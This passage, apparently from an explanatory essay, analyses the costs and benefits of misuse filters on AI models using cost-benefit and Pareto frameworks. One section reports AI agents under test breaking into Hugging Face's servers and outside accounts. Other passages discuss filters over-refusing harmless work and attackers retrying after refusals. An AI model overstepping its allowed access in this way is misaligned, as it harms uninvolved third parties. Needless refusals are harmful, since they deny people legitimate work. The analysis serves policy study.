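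We can treat the pooled figure as if it were the example's *R*, keeping *P*, *N* and *f* the same and letting one sixth of the prevented harm move elsewhere, as in the table. If *R* is 1.4, *a* is about 30% and the filter saves 18 or 19 lives a year. If *R* is 2.62, *a* is about 62% and the filter saves 39. At $10 million a life, the filter has to save 25 lives a year to cover its cost, so *R* has to be about 1.67. The trial's range includes values well below and well above that, so we can't tell from it whether the filter is worth having.

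The trial measured success at laboratory tasks, not the chance of an attack. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so it may have missed obstacles that models do little to remove. But a real attacker might have more skill, more time and a better model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help, based on the company's own assessments rather than a comparable trial. Developers have generally acted on the upper end of the range. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful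 help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

### What the filter stops and what moves elsewhere

Developers estimate *f* by having testers try to misuse the protected model. If the testers fail, a real attacker may fail too, but Shah and colleagues caution that the attacker may put in much more effort, and that relating the difficulty of getting past a safeguard to the overall risk requires more research. A filter that stops 75% of dangerous test requests might prevent less than 75% of attacks, because an attacker can try again after a refusal, or more than 75%, because an attacker may need dozens of good answers and give up after missing a few.

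Displacement depends mostly on what else is available. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can impose a filter on every copy. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

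A filter on a new closed model may therefore lose much of its value in the first year. Suppose the example safeguard saves 50 lives a year for four months and then, once an equally capable open model appears, 10 a year. Over twelve months it saves about 23 lives, just short of the 25 that would justify its cost. A developer who removed it after four months would have spent $83 million and saved about 17 lives, which is a good return. The same reasoning would apply to the developer's next model.

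However, an average lag of four months on a general index may not predict the lag for any particular dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open models trailed by about seven months. Even a short delay can also be worth more than the lives it saves directly if defenders use the time. OpenAI gives this reason for offering its cybersecurity models to defenders now, before attackers have similar tools at scale.

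### What users lose

False refusals are now rare for the average user of a well-made filter. Anthropic's first filters of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened both the user's request and the model's answer. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on screening with less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system runs a check that takes very little computation on every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It adds roughly 1% to computation, according to *Exstill*.

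Suppose each user in the example sends 1,000 requests a year and loses $4 of time to each false refusal. A false refusal rate of 0.05% then costs each user $2.00 a year, the figure assumed for the example safeguard. At 0.38%, each user loses $15.20 a year and all users together lose $1.5 billion, three times what the filter's protection is worth. Whether such a filter is worth having can therefore depend on the engineering that reduces false refusals.

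Averages are of little use to specialists, though. The first filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one widely used test but 26% of those in a much harder one. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that spending more on computing would partly fix the problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models handle biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. The two refused similar shares of the toxin sequences (83% and 76%, with overlapping margins of error), so most of Sonnet's extra refusals of harmless sequences seem to have added no caution about toxins. A low rate of false refusals is not enough by itself, since a model that screened nothing would also have one.

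A safeguard can also make the product worse without refusing. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system usually sends it to a weaker model. Tech Jack Solutions cites Anthropic's early estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the safeguards cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. On a broader set of tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of those it received. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks and lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point. The two models handled different tasks, so this is only a rough measure of the loss.

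Anthropic accepted these losses deliberately. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists therefore lost most of the new model's benefit so that other people could have it sooner. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, but it conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

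OpenAI has published fewer figures on the costs of its safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every task in which the model uses tools, but gives no figure. OpenAI also claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirm this, part of the burden on users comes from imprecise safeguards and will shrink as they improve. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening the security of its research systems after one of its tests went wrong in July, an incident described below.

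### Letting vetted users through

Tiered access reduces the burden on legitimate users by giving a less restricted model to people the developer has vetted. It is most useful when attackers and defenders might make the same request. Someone who protects a bank's network may need to know how to break into it, and a filter cannot distinguish them from an attacker from the request alone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from all the leading models.

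OpenAI applied this approach to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction. The company therefore released Astra broadly with strict safeguards and reserved its advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. These included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak, its programme for approved security work.

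The difference between tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests. The previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. Approved users of the first tier, Daybreak Blue, had the same model without the outer filters, but it still completed only 2.0% because its training led it to refuse. A specialised model in the stricter tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Removing a filter evidently helps users little with such requests if the model would refuse them anyway. The test understates Blue's value, because Blue was meant mainly for less sensitive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents.

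Tiers require applicants to prove their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and secure their accounts, and some attackers may still get through or steal an approved account. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends $20 million vetting the users who bear $120 million of the $200 million loss from blocked work, and that giving them access raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.005 percentage points. The tier saves $100 million after the cost of vetting, but expected deaths rise by five a year, a loss of $50 million at the same VSL. The tier is worth adding on these numbers, but it would not be if the added risk were more than twice as large.

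By late November 2026, an OpenAI help page listed Daybreak Red as open only to approved businesses and other organisations. Individuals could apply for Blue, but Blue reduced refusals on Astra only inside an organisation approved for Red, so an independent security researcher with legitimate work would normally have faced the standard safeguards. Astra might also flag legitimate activity by mistake, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted before the release. OpenAI warned that this could include tasks with no apparent connection to security, or an agent that had been running for a long time.

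### A breach at an outside company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. According to The Decoder, the agents also affected four accounts on four other services.

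No human attacker was involved, so it makes little sense to ask what attackers could have done without the model. The AI system supplied all of the risk, so *a* was 100%. The fraction *f* is also easier to study than usual, because investigators can replay the event. OpenAI did so and believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. The company was judging its own safeguards, but outsiders could in principle repeat the test.

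The breach also showed how expensive a false refusal can be. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events. According to The Record, the team complained that the models' safety filters blocked its analysis. Refusing a company's questions about an attack on its own servers costs far more than the $4 assumed above. An average cost per refusal will miss these rare, expensive cases if they occur mainly in emergencies.

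Axios also reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Accidents of this size now happen often enough that a developer that tightened its testing could eventually count them to check whether they became rarer.

### Visible costs and invisible benefits

Nobody can run the same check on the disaster the example filter is meant to prevent. In the example, the filter halves the expected rate of attacks, from one every 1,000 years to one every 2,000. The chance of seeing no attack over ten years is 99.0% without the filter and 99.5% with it, so a decade without an attack barely helps distinguish the two rates. It would take about 6,000 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower rate by twenty to one. Even if the filter worked as designed, the chance of going that long without an attack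 would be only about 5%.

By contrast, 100 million users who each send 1,000 requests a year send a million requests in about five minutes. If the filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of these, that makes about 500 false refusals, enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value. Somebody still has to judge which refusals were mistaken, but the developer can sample them every day, and it already knows the computing cost from its bills.

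This gives people inside a company a reason to weaken safeguards. If a manager switched off the example filter, complaints would fall immediately and there would be a 99.9% chance of no attack in the following year, so the decision would look right even if it were wrong. The opposite mistake is also possible. A developer or regulator who likes a safeguard can claim that it saves almost any number of lives without fear of being proved wrong.

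Some of the costs are just as hard to see. A log of refusals does not include a biologist who stopped asking, or the patients who would have had a drug sooner if she had kept going. Counting only what the logs record would therefore understate both the costs and the benefits to bystanders.

Researchers can measure the parts of the formula separately. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues provide evidence about *a*, replayed incidents about *f*, and the release dates of open models about *D*. Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma", since AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A larger trial could narrow the range for *a* within a year or two, although by then its participants would be using outdated models. *P* is likely to remain a judgement, and if experts' judgements of it differ by a factor of ten, so will the estimate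 of lives saved, however carefully researchers measure the other terms.

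## Tests that require everyone to benefit

Some tests approve a safety measure only if nobody loses by it. Economists call a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. The example safeguard is not a Pareto improvement as it stands, because it costs each user $2.50 a year and gives them protection worth only $1.67. It would become one if bystanders paid users a small sum to cover the difference, or if the safeguard also slightly lowered the risk of human extinction.

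### Four versions of the test

Let *u*(*M*) be how well off a person is with the measure, and *u*(*B*) how well off the same person is without it (the baseline).

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Universal benefit | *u*(*M*) > *u*(*B*) for everyone affected |
| Strict Pareto improvement | *u*(*M*) ≥ *u*(*B*) for everyone, and *u*(*M*) > *u*(*B*) for at least one person |
| Ex ante Pareto | As for a strict Pareto improvement, where *u* is each person's expected well-being before anyone knows the outcome |
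| Ex post Pareto | As for a strict Pareto improvement, where *u* is each person's actual well-being once the outcome is known |

If a payment left every user exactly as well off as before, the filter would be a strict Pareto improvement but would not benefit everyone. An analyst who requires everyone to benefit must also choose whether to judge benefit by people's prospects or by their outcomes, and that choice usually matters more. Home insurance is a good bet ex ante for a cautious homeowner, but most homeowners lose money on it ex post because they pay the premium and their house never burns down.

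The example safeguard resembles insurance. In nearly every year there is no attack to stop, and every user ends up $2.50 poorer. Even in a year when the filter stops an attack, all but about 33,000 of the 100 million users would have survived without it. Judged by actual outcomes (ex post), the filter would pass only in a year when it prevented human extinction. Hardly any safeguard against a rare disaster can do better, so supporters of these tests have to judge safeguards by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante), as all the figures below do.

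### The example safeguard, with and without payments

Ex ante, each user loses $0.83 a year and each bystander gains $1.67, so the filter fails the test. The users' combined loss is $83 million, a quarter of the bystanders' combined gain. If each bystander pays $0.42, each user receives $0.84 and has a net gain of $0.01, while each bystander still gains $1.25. With these payments, the filter passes every ex ante version of the test.

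Suppose instead that there are no payments, but the filter also cuts the yearly risk of human extinction by one in ten million. At a VSL of $10 million, this reduction is worth $1.00 to each person now alive (whether extinction also harms people who would then never be born is a separate question). Each user now has a net gain of $0.17, so the filter passes.

However, the $2.50 is an average, and false refusals mostly affect specialists. Suppose one million researchers bear costs of $60 each, and the other 99 million users share the remaining $190 million, or about $1.92 each. Each researcher then loses about $57, so the filter fails the test again, although every other user gains about $0.75.

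| Version of the filter | Each researcher | Each other user | Each bystander | Does everyone gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −$0.83 | −$0.83 | +$1.67 | No |
| Bystanders pay $0.42 each | +$0.01 | +$0.01 | +$1.25 | Yes |
| Filter also cuts extinction risk | +$0.17 | +$0.17 | +$2.67 | Yes |
| Same, with uneven costs | −$57.33 | +$0.75 | +$2.67 | No |

The average user gains $0.17 whether the costs are even or uneven. An analyst who treats users as a single group will therefore approve the filter, but it fails the test if researchers are considered separately. Broader groups make the test easier to pass. Across the whole country, the average gain is $0.83 per person even with the original filter, but an analyst who averages over everyone is only checking whether total gains exceed total losses.

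Finer groups have the opposite effect. A user with a slightly below-average VSL of $9 million loses $0.10 a year in the version with extinction risk and even costs, which the table lists as a gain for everyone. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst groups people. Only groups of one person fit the idea that nobody should lose, and no analyst has data that detailed.

### Reasons for insisting that nobody loses

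The strongest reason for requiring everyone to benefit is moral. If nobody loses, nobody has to sacrifice for somebody else, and a researcher cannot complain that the developer used her to protect strangers. But rejecting a measure can also sacrifice people. Without the example safeguard, each user is $0.83 a year better off and 50 more people are expected to die. Under the test, those deaths are not grounds for complaint because they happen in the baseline, where the safeguard is absent.

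Supporters also say that everyone could consent to a change that benefits them, but people who could consent have not necessarily done so, and some would hold out for a larger payment. People can also agree because they are mistaken. Suppose chemists believe that a planned filter will block mostly programmers, while programmers believe it will block mostly chemists. Both groups approve, though at least one is wrong. If AI becomes able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, consent would justify very little. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) raise this problem in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* and suggest counting consent only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

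A more technical reason is that the tests need no comparison between people. To find that a user loses $0.83, we weigh her protection against her own costs, without deciding whether a dollar matters more to her than to a bystander. But without such comparisons, the tests often give no ranking. *CBA Generalized* describes a split among economists since the 1930s between those who accept only the Pareto criterion, unless somebody states their value judgements openly, and those who prefer cost-benefit analysis. It agrees with the second group that the Pareto criterion cannot rank all policies. In the example, any payment from bystanders between about $0.42 and $1.67 makes both groups better off. Choosing among those payments requires a comparison between people, because it means deciding who deserves more of the gain.

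### Equal prospects and unequal outcomes

Some philosophers reject the ex ante test even when everyone's prospects improve. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children who will soon go blind. A stranger can choose one of two medicines to give to both. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected value of 0.825, so it is better for both ex ante.

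Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa should still choose the first. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be the lucky one, she would refuse to leave the unlucky one so badly off for the other's sake. So she knows she would choose the first if she had full information, and it would be irrational to choose differently just because she lacks it.

The argument depends on giving extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. Someone who only adds up well-being would choose the second medicine even with full information, since 1 plus 0.65 is more than twice 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose children for the example to set aside the idea that Teresa should respect people's own choices about risk. That idea has more force for adults who choose to use an AI system, but not for bystanders.

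The argument has little force for the example safeguard, because a developer with full information would switch the filter off in years without an attack, which are nearly all of them. It matters more for frequent accidents. Suppose another filter costs each of the 100 million users $2.50 a year and prevents 17 deaths among them annually, though nobody can predict whose. The protection is worth $1.70 to each user, so every user has better prospects without the filter. But a developer with full information would know which 17 people would die without it, and would have to weigh their lives against $2.50 from every user. A developer that would keep the filter in that case should also keep it when nobody knows who would die.

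A similar choice arose in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force considered routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. It judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, and recommended against screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the recommendation made women with undiagnosed cancer considerably worse off.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different objection, that the principle is not fully defined. One person can fit several descriptions, and her prospects may depend on which one we use. "User number 7" has a tiny chance of dying in an attack, but she might also be "the first victim of the next attack". The paper rejects a lenient reading, on which a policy need only be better for people under one suitable way of describing them, because that makes the principle equivalent to a version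 of utilitarianism. It prefers a strict reading, on which a policy must be better for people however we describe them. Few safeguards would pass, since most users also fit the description "someone whom no attack will ever reach", and under that description a filter burdens them without any benefit.

### Paying the losers

When a measure leaves some people worse off, the usual response is to compensate them. Cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, while a Pareto test requires that they actually do. In the original example, this is fairly easy in theory. A government could collect $0.42 from each bystander and have the developer cut its price by $0.84. The payment would have to be compulsory to prevent free riding, so the scheme would not rest on everyone's consent.

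Compensation becomes much harder when losses vary within a group. *Pigou Creates Losers* (Sallee, 2019) examines a petrol tax meant to charge drivers for their carbon emissions. In principle, such a tax raises enough money for everyone to come out ahead. But the government cannot refund people in proportion to the petrol they buy, since that would cancel the incentive to buy less. It has to base refunds on characteristics such as income, family structure and location, and in US survey data these predicted only about a third of the variation in households' spending on petrol. Even under the most detailed refund scheme Sallee tried, more than a third of households still lost. Spending on electricity, natural gas, alcohol and tobacco was no easier to predict.

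Sallee also shows that, in general, the smaller the average gain from a policy, the more precisely the payments have to match people's losses. In the version of the example safeguard with uneven costs, the developer needs $57 million, or $0.29 from each bystander, to compensate the one million researchers if it can identify them. If it can pay only the same amount to every user, it needs $5.7 billion, ten times the filter's net benefit of $550 million. If it can narrow the search to five million people with laboratory or university accounts, paying all of them would take $287 million, which the winners could still afford.

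Paying people for each refusal would target the losses better, but it would reward anyone who sent requests that the filter blocks, including attackers. Tiered access may be a cheaper way to reduce the researchers' losses directly.

### Vetoes and packages

These tests let a single loser block a measure. A population of 300 million will nearly always include one, and someone who knows that her refusal is decisive has a reason to exaggerate her loss. Sallee notes that private bargaining doesn't avoid this, because the parties don't know one another's true losses. Glick and Lozada (2021) observe in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* that a lawsuit always has a winner and a loser. If every judgment had to be a Pareto improvement, no court could enforce a safety law against a developer that broke it.

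One answer is to judge many measures together. Suppose each of ten safety rules gives everyone $1 of protection and costs each person in a different tenth of the population $5. Each rule fails the test by itself, because the people who pay for it lose $4. If all ten are adopted, each person gets $10 of protection for $5, so everyone gains. The same reasoning can justify a legal system in which people sometimes lose a case but are better off for having courts.

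A package of rules can benefit everyone only if the losses from different rules fall on different people. If the same biologists bear the cost of every rule, they lose $40 each, and combining the rules makes their complaint stronger. A package can also benefit everyone while including a bad rule. An eleventh rule that cost everyone $3 and protected nobody would still leave each person $2 ahead. To catch this, the government would have to compare the package with the same package without that rule, as well as with doing nothing.

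### The status quo and who owes whom

The tests favour whatever arrangement is already in place. Adding the example filter fails because users would lose $0.83 each, but once the filter is running, removing it also fails because bystanders would lose $1.67 each. Sallee grants that somebody trying to maximise welfare has no reason to give the existing distribution priority. He looks for Pareto improvements because, in practice, a small number of losers can stop a reform.

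Choosing a baseline can also mean assuming, without argument, who has a right to what. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* discusses a rule against toxic waste that would leave nobody worse off if the people exposed to the pollution compensated the polluter. Many people would find that payment outrageous. The same objection applies to the $0.42 that bystanders pay in the example, because they are paying to reduce a risk that other people imposed on them.

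If bystanders are instead entitled to the safety they would have without the AI model, the payments reverse and users owe bystanders. The yearly chance of an attack would be 0.02% without the model, against 0.05% with the filtered model. The difference raises each bystander's risk of death by one in ten million, which is valued at $1.00 a year. Users would therefore owe bystanders $200 million a year in total, or $2.00 per user. This baseline seems fairer when a developer has released a dangerous product without asking anyone. But it also lets every bystander veto any new technology that carries some risk, unless somebody compensates them. Pareto tests cannot decide between the two baselines, because each test needs a baseline to start from.

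Preferences about other people cause another problem. If someone hates a religious minority and wants its members left unprotected, a filter that protects them makes him worse off by his own standards, so he can veto it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid this by counting only self-interested preferences. But that would also exclude a grandmother's wish for her grandchildren to outlive her, and such wishes may be a large part of why many people value a lower risk of extinction.

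### Sharing the gains of advanced AI

Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to the development of AI as a whole. They consider a future in which AI greatly exceeds human abilities and makes the world far richer, but may also destroy it. In their example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan has never heard of AI but still shares the risk, so fairness entitles her to a share of the gains if things go well. They call this goal "universal benefit", and it covers everyone alive at the time and anyone else whom the arrival of such AI could harm.

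Bostrom and colleagues propose a weaker standard than the universal-benefit test. They ask for "some share" and a reasonable degree of compensation, which might not fully offset the risk. If AI raised the girl's risk of death by one in a million, valued at $10 at the example's rate, a payment of $3 would give her a share and still leave her worse off. They also present this standard as one consideration among several, including rapid progress and safety, rather than as a condition that a policy must meet.

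They extend their reasoning to other risks with the Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider having people compensated for a risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. Bostrom and colleagues caution that an innovator who has to pay for every risk to others but receives nothing for the benefits to others may innovate too little, and that the result could be worse than if the innovator ignored both the risks and the benefits. A developer whose model helped to cure diseases could make that argument against paying bystanders $1.00 each.

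Self-interest might also support sharing. When Bostrom and colleagues wrote, nobody could be sure who would build such an AI or where. Most people would rather have a secure share of enormous wealth than a small chance of owning nearly all of it, so they had reason to agree in advance to divide the gains. This argument weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify. Even then, sharing would cost the winners relatively little. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year.

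Growth is central to the engineer Eric Drexler's case. In his London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that cooperating would then be a safer way than fighting to become better off. A later article with the same title explains this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of a person's resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being.

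Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and the total grows a thousandfold. A country that keeps its half has 1,000 times what it had before, and one that seizes 90% has 1,800 times. On the logarithmic scale, seizing the larger share increases the gain by only about 9%, which is too little to justify a war. However, the goal has a weakness. Even the seizure would be a Pareto improvement if it happened without a fight, because the country left with 10% would still have 200 times its original resources.

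*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which expresses hope that humans and AI systems will reach Pareto-improving agreements, acknowledges a similar point about bargaining. Parties that start with more typically gain more from trade, and the theory doesn't guarantee a fair result. The later article on "Paretotopian" outcomes also requires only that almost everyone be better off and almost nobody worse off. Under this standard, a single loser can't veto a change, but somebody has to decide how many losers are acceptable and how much they may lose.

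### A safety rule that both firms prefer

Sometimes a safety rule benefits the very firms that have to obey it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, the developer brings the model to safety level *g* and the specialist raises it to a final level *s*. The product earns revenue equal to *s*. With an even split, the payoffs are

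developer: *s*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Without regulation, the developer chooses a safety level *g* of 1/4, the specialist raises the final level *s* to 1/2, and each earns 3/16. If the law requires *g* to be at least 1/2 and *s* to be at least 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns 1/4.

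The firms could not reach this result with a promise. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn 5/16 by stopping at a final level of 3/4, and the developer would be left with 1/8, less than it earns without an agreement. A binding rule would prevent this, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation. Dasdan assumes a similar structure for the AI race, in which every actor would be better off if all held back. But a company that expects to win may lose from a general slowdown, which would then not be a Pareto improvement.

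A weak rule can have the opposite effect. Suppose the law requires only the specialist to reach a final safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the firms would choose without regulation. The developer can now do less, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. With an even split of revenue, it would do no safety work. The firms therefore agree to give the developer about 88% of the revenue, which keeps it doing some of the work. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.37, and by the same formulas the specialist's falls to zero.

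Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the game, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire whenever the two firms share the revenue. They also prove that raising the required level slightly for both firms can always make both better off. Simulations that added product performance as a second quality produced both effects too.

The game counts only the payoffs to its two firms, though. It treats customers as a source of revenue, which doubles from 1/2 to 1 under the better rule, and leaves out what they gain or lose by paying it. It also leaves out bystanders, who would presumably benefit if a safer product harmed fewer of them. The model assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which is plausible when safety means reliability. But the example safeguard, a filter, makes the product less useful to its buyers and mostly protects people who don't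 buy it. A rule requiring such a filter could reduce both firms' payoffs and still be worth having.

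## Cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses in money and approves a measure if the total is positive, even if some people lose by it. The example safeguard passes because its benefits are $500 million a year and its costs are $250 million, although each user is $0.83 worse off.

### From possible compensation to a single sum

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that leave some people worse off. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay the compensation. Kaldor thought that economists could establish whether compensation was possible, but that the decision to pay it was political.

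To apply the test, an analyst measures each winner's gain as the most she would pay for the policy, and each loser's loss as the least he would accept to put up with it. If the gains total more than the losses, some set of payments would leave everyone better off. In the example, bystanders would pay up to $333 million a year for the filter, and users would accept it for $83 million. The difference, $250 million, equals the filter's total benefit minus its total cost. The analyst can therefore do this subtraction without working out the payments or knowing who wins and who loses.

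This also means that uneven costs don't affect the result. If one million researchers each bear $60 of the $250 million, the total is unchanged and the filter still passes. At $10 million a life, the filter breaks even if it saves 25 lives a year. It saves 50, at a cost of $5 million each. With the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million a life, saving 18 would be enough.

A regulator can apply the Kaldor-Hicks test without detailed data on every citizen, and no single loser can veto a measure. But the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and a user who loses $0.83 gains nothing from compensation that is never paid. Hicks hoped that over many policies most people would gain more than they lost. This is the argument for judging rules as a package, and it fails if the same biologists lose under every rule.

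### When adopting and repealing both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a policy can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, and that its repeal can also pass once the policy is in force. Suppose a safety rule moves engineers from building AI medical assistants to protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, and affects only two towns.

| | North has | South has |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | Two assistants | One security team |
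| With the rule | One assistant | Two security teams |

Each town would rather have one assistant and one team than two of either. If the towns adopt the rule, South could give its extra team to North. North would then have one of each, which it prefers to two assistants, and South would be no worse off than before, so the rule passes the test. But once the rule is in force, the towns could repeal it, and North could give the restored assistant to South. South would then have one of each, which it prefers to two teams, and North would still have one assistant, so the repeal also passes.

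The results conflict because the value of another security team depends on what each town already has. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if reversing it would fail the test. Here, that remedy rules out both the rule and its repeal, so it can't settle which is better.

The example safeguard doesn't have this problem. Once the filter is running, users would pay about $83 million a year to remove it, but bystanders would want at least $333 million to give it up. These sums are too small per person to change what anyone can afford. Reversals are more likely when a policy changes incomes and prices across the whole economy, as a decision to develop AI that replaces most human work would.

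### Whose dollars count

Willingness to pay depends on income, so adding up dollars gives more weight to the interests of richer people. Suppose a developer could build a second filter that also costs its users $250 million a year and saves 100 lives annually in a poor foreign country. People there have a tenth of the users' income and a VSL of $1 million. The annual benefit is only $100 million, so the filter fails the cost-benefit test, although it saves twice as many lives as the example safeguard at the same cost.

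One reply is to use distributional weights. The analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by

*w* = (*A* / *Y*)^*k*,

where *Y* is the person's income, *A* is a reference income (here, that of the users), and *k* expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *k* is 1, each dollar of benefit to the foreigners counts ten times. The total becomes $1 billion and the second filter passes. The lower VSL and the higher weight cancel out, so every life counts as $10 million. If *k* is 2, a foreigner's life counts as $100 million, ten times as much as a user's. That is an odd result, and it suggests that a *k* of 2 does not fit with a VSL that rises only in proportion to income.

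US agencies usually take a simpler approach and apply one VSL to everyone in the country. This works well when somebody else pays for the protection, but not when poor people pay for their own. If the foreigners had to bear the $250 million themselves, they would pay $2.5 million per life saved, even though they would rather spend anything above $1 million on food or clinics. An analyst who valued each of their lives at $10 million would still approve the filter. An analyst who used weights would reject it, because the weights would raise its costs and benefits by the same proportion and the costs would still be higher.

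Choosing *k* means deciding how much a dollar matters to one person compared with another, a judgement the Kaldor-Hicks test was supposed to avoid. Some economists would therefore leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. That is reasonable if the government does redistribute, but Sallee's work on petrol taxes shows how hard it is to identify the individuals who lost. In 2023 the US government allowed weights in Circular A-4, its guidance for regulators, and suggested a *k* of 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025.

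The bystanders' net gain from the original safeguard is four times the users' net loss, so weights would change the result only if a dollar mattered more than four times as much to a user as to a bystander. People who use AI models are unlikely to be that much poorer than people who don't.

### How much to spend on avoiding extinction

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000).

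In Jones's model, society has income *y* and chooses how much of it, *x*, to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. It consumes the rest, *c*. The problem is to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is well-being from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the risk of extinction given the spending, *V* is the well-being people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

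*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Society should keep spending until the two are equal. If *s* is the share of income spent, we can rewrite the condition as

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

The term *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. For an American it is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the average yearly consumption of $56,000. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. Multiplying the terms gives

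0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so he concludes that society should probably spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

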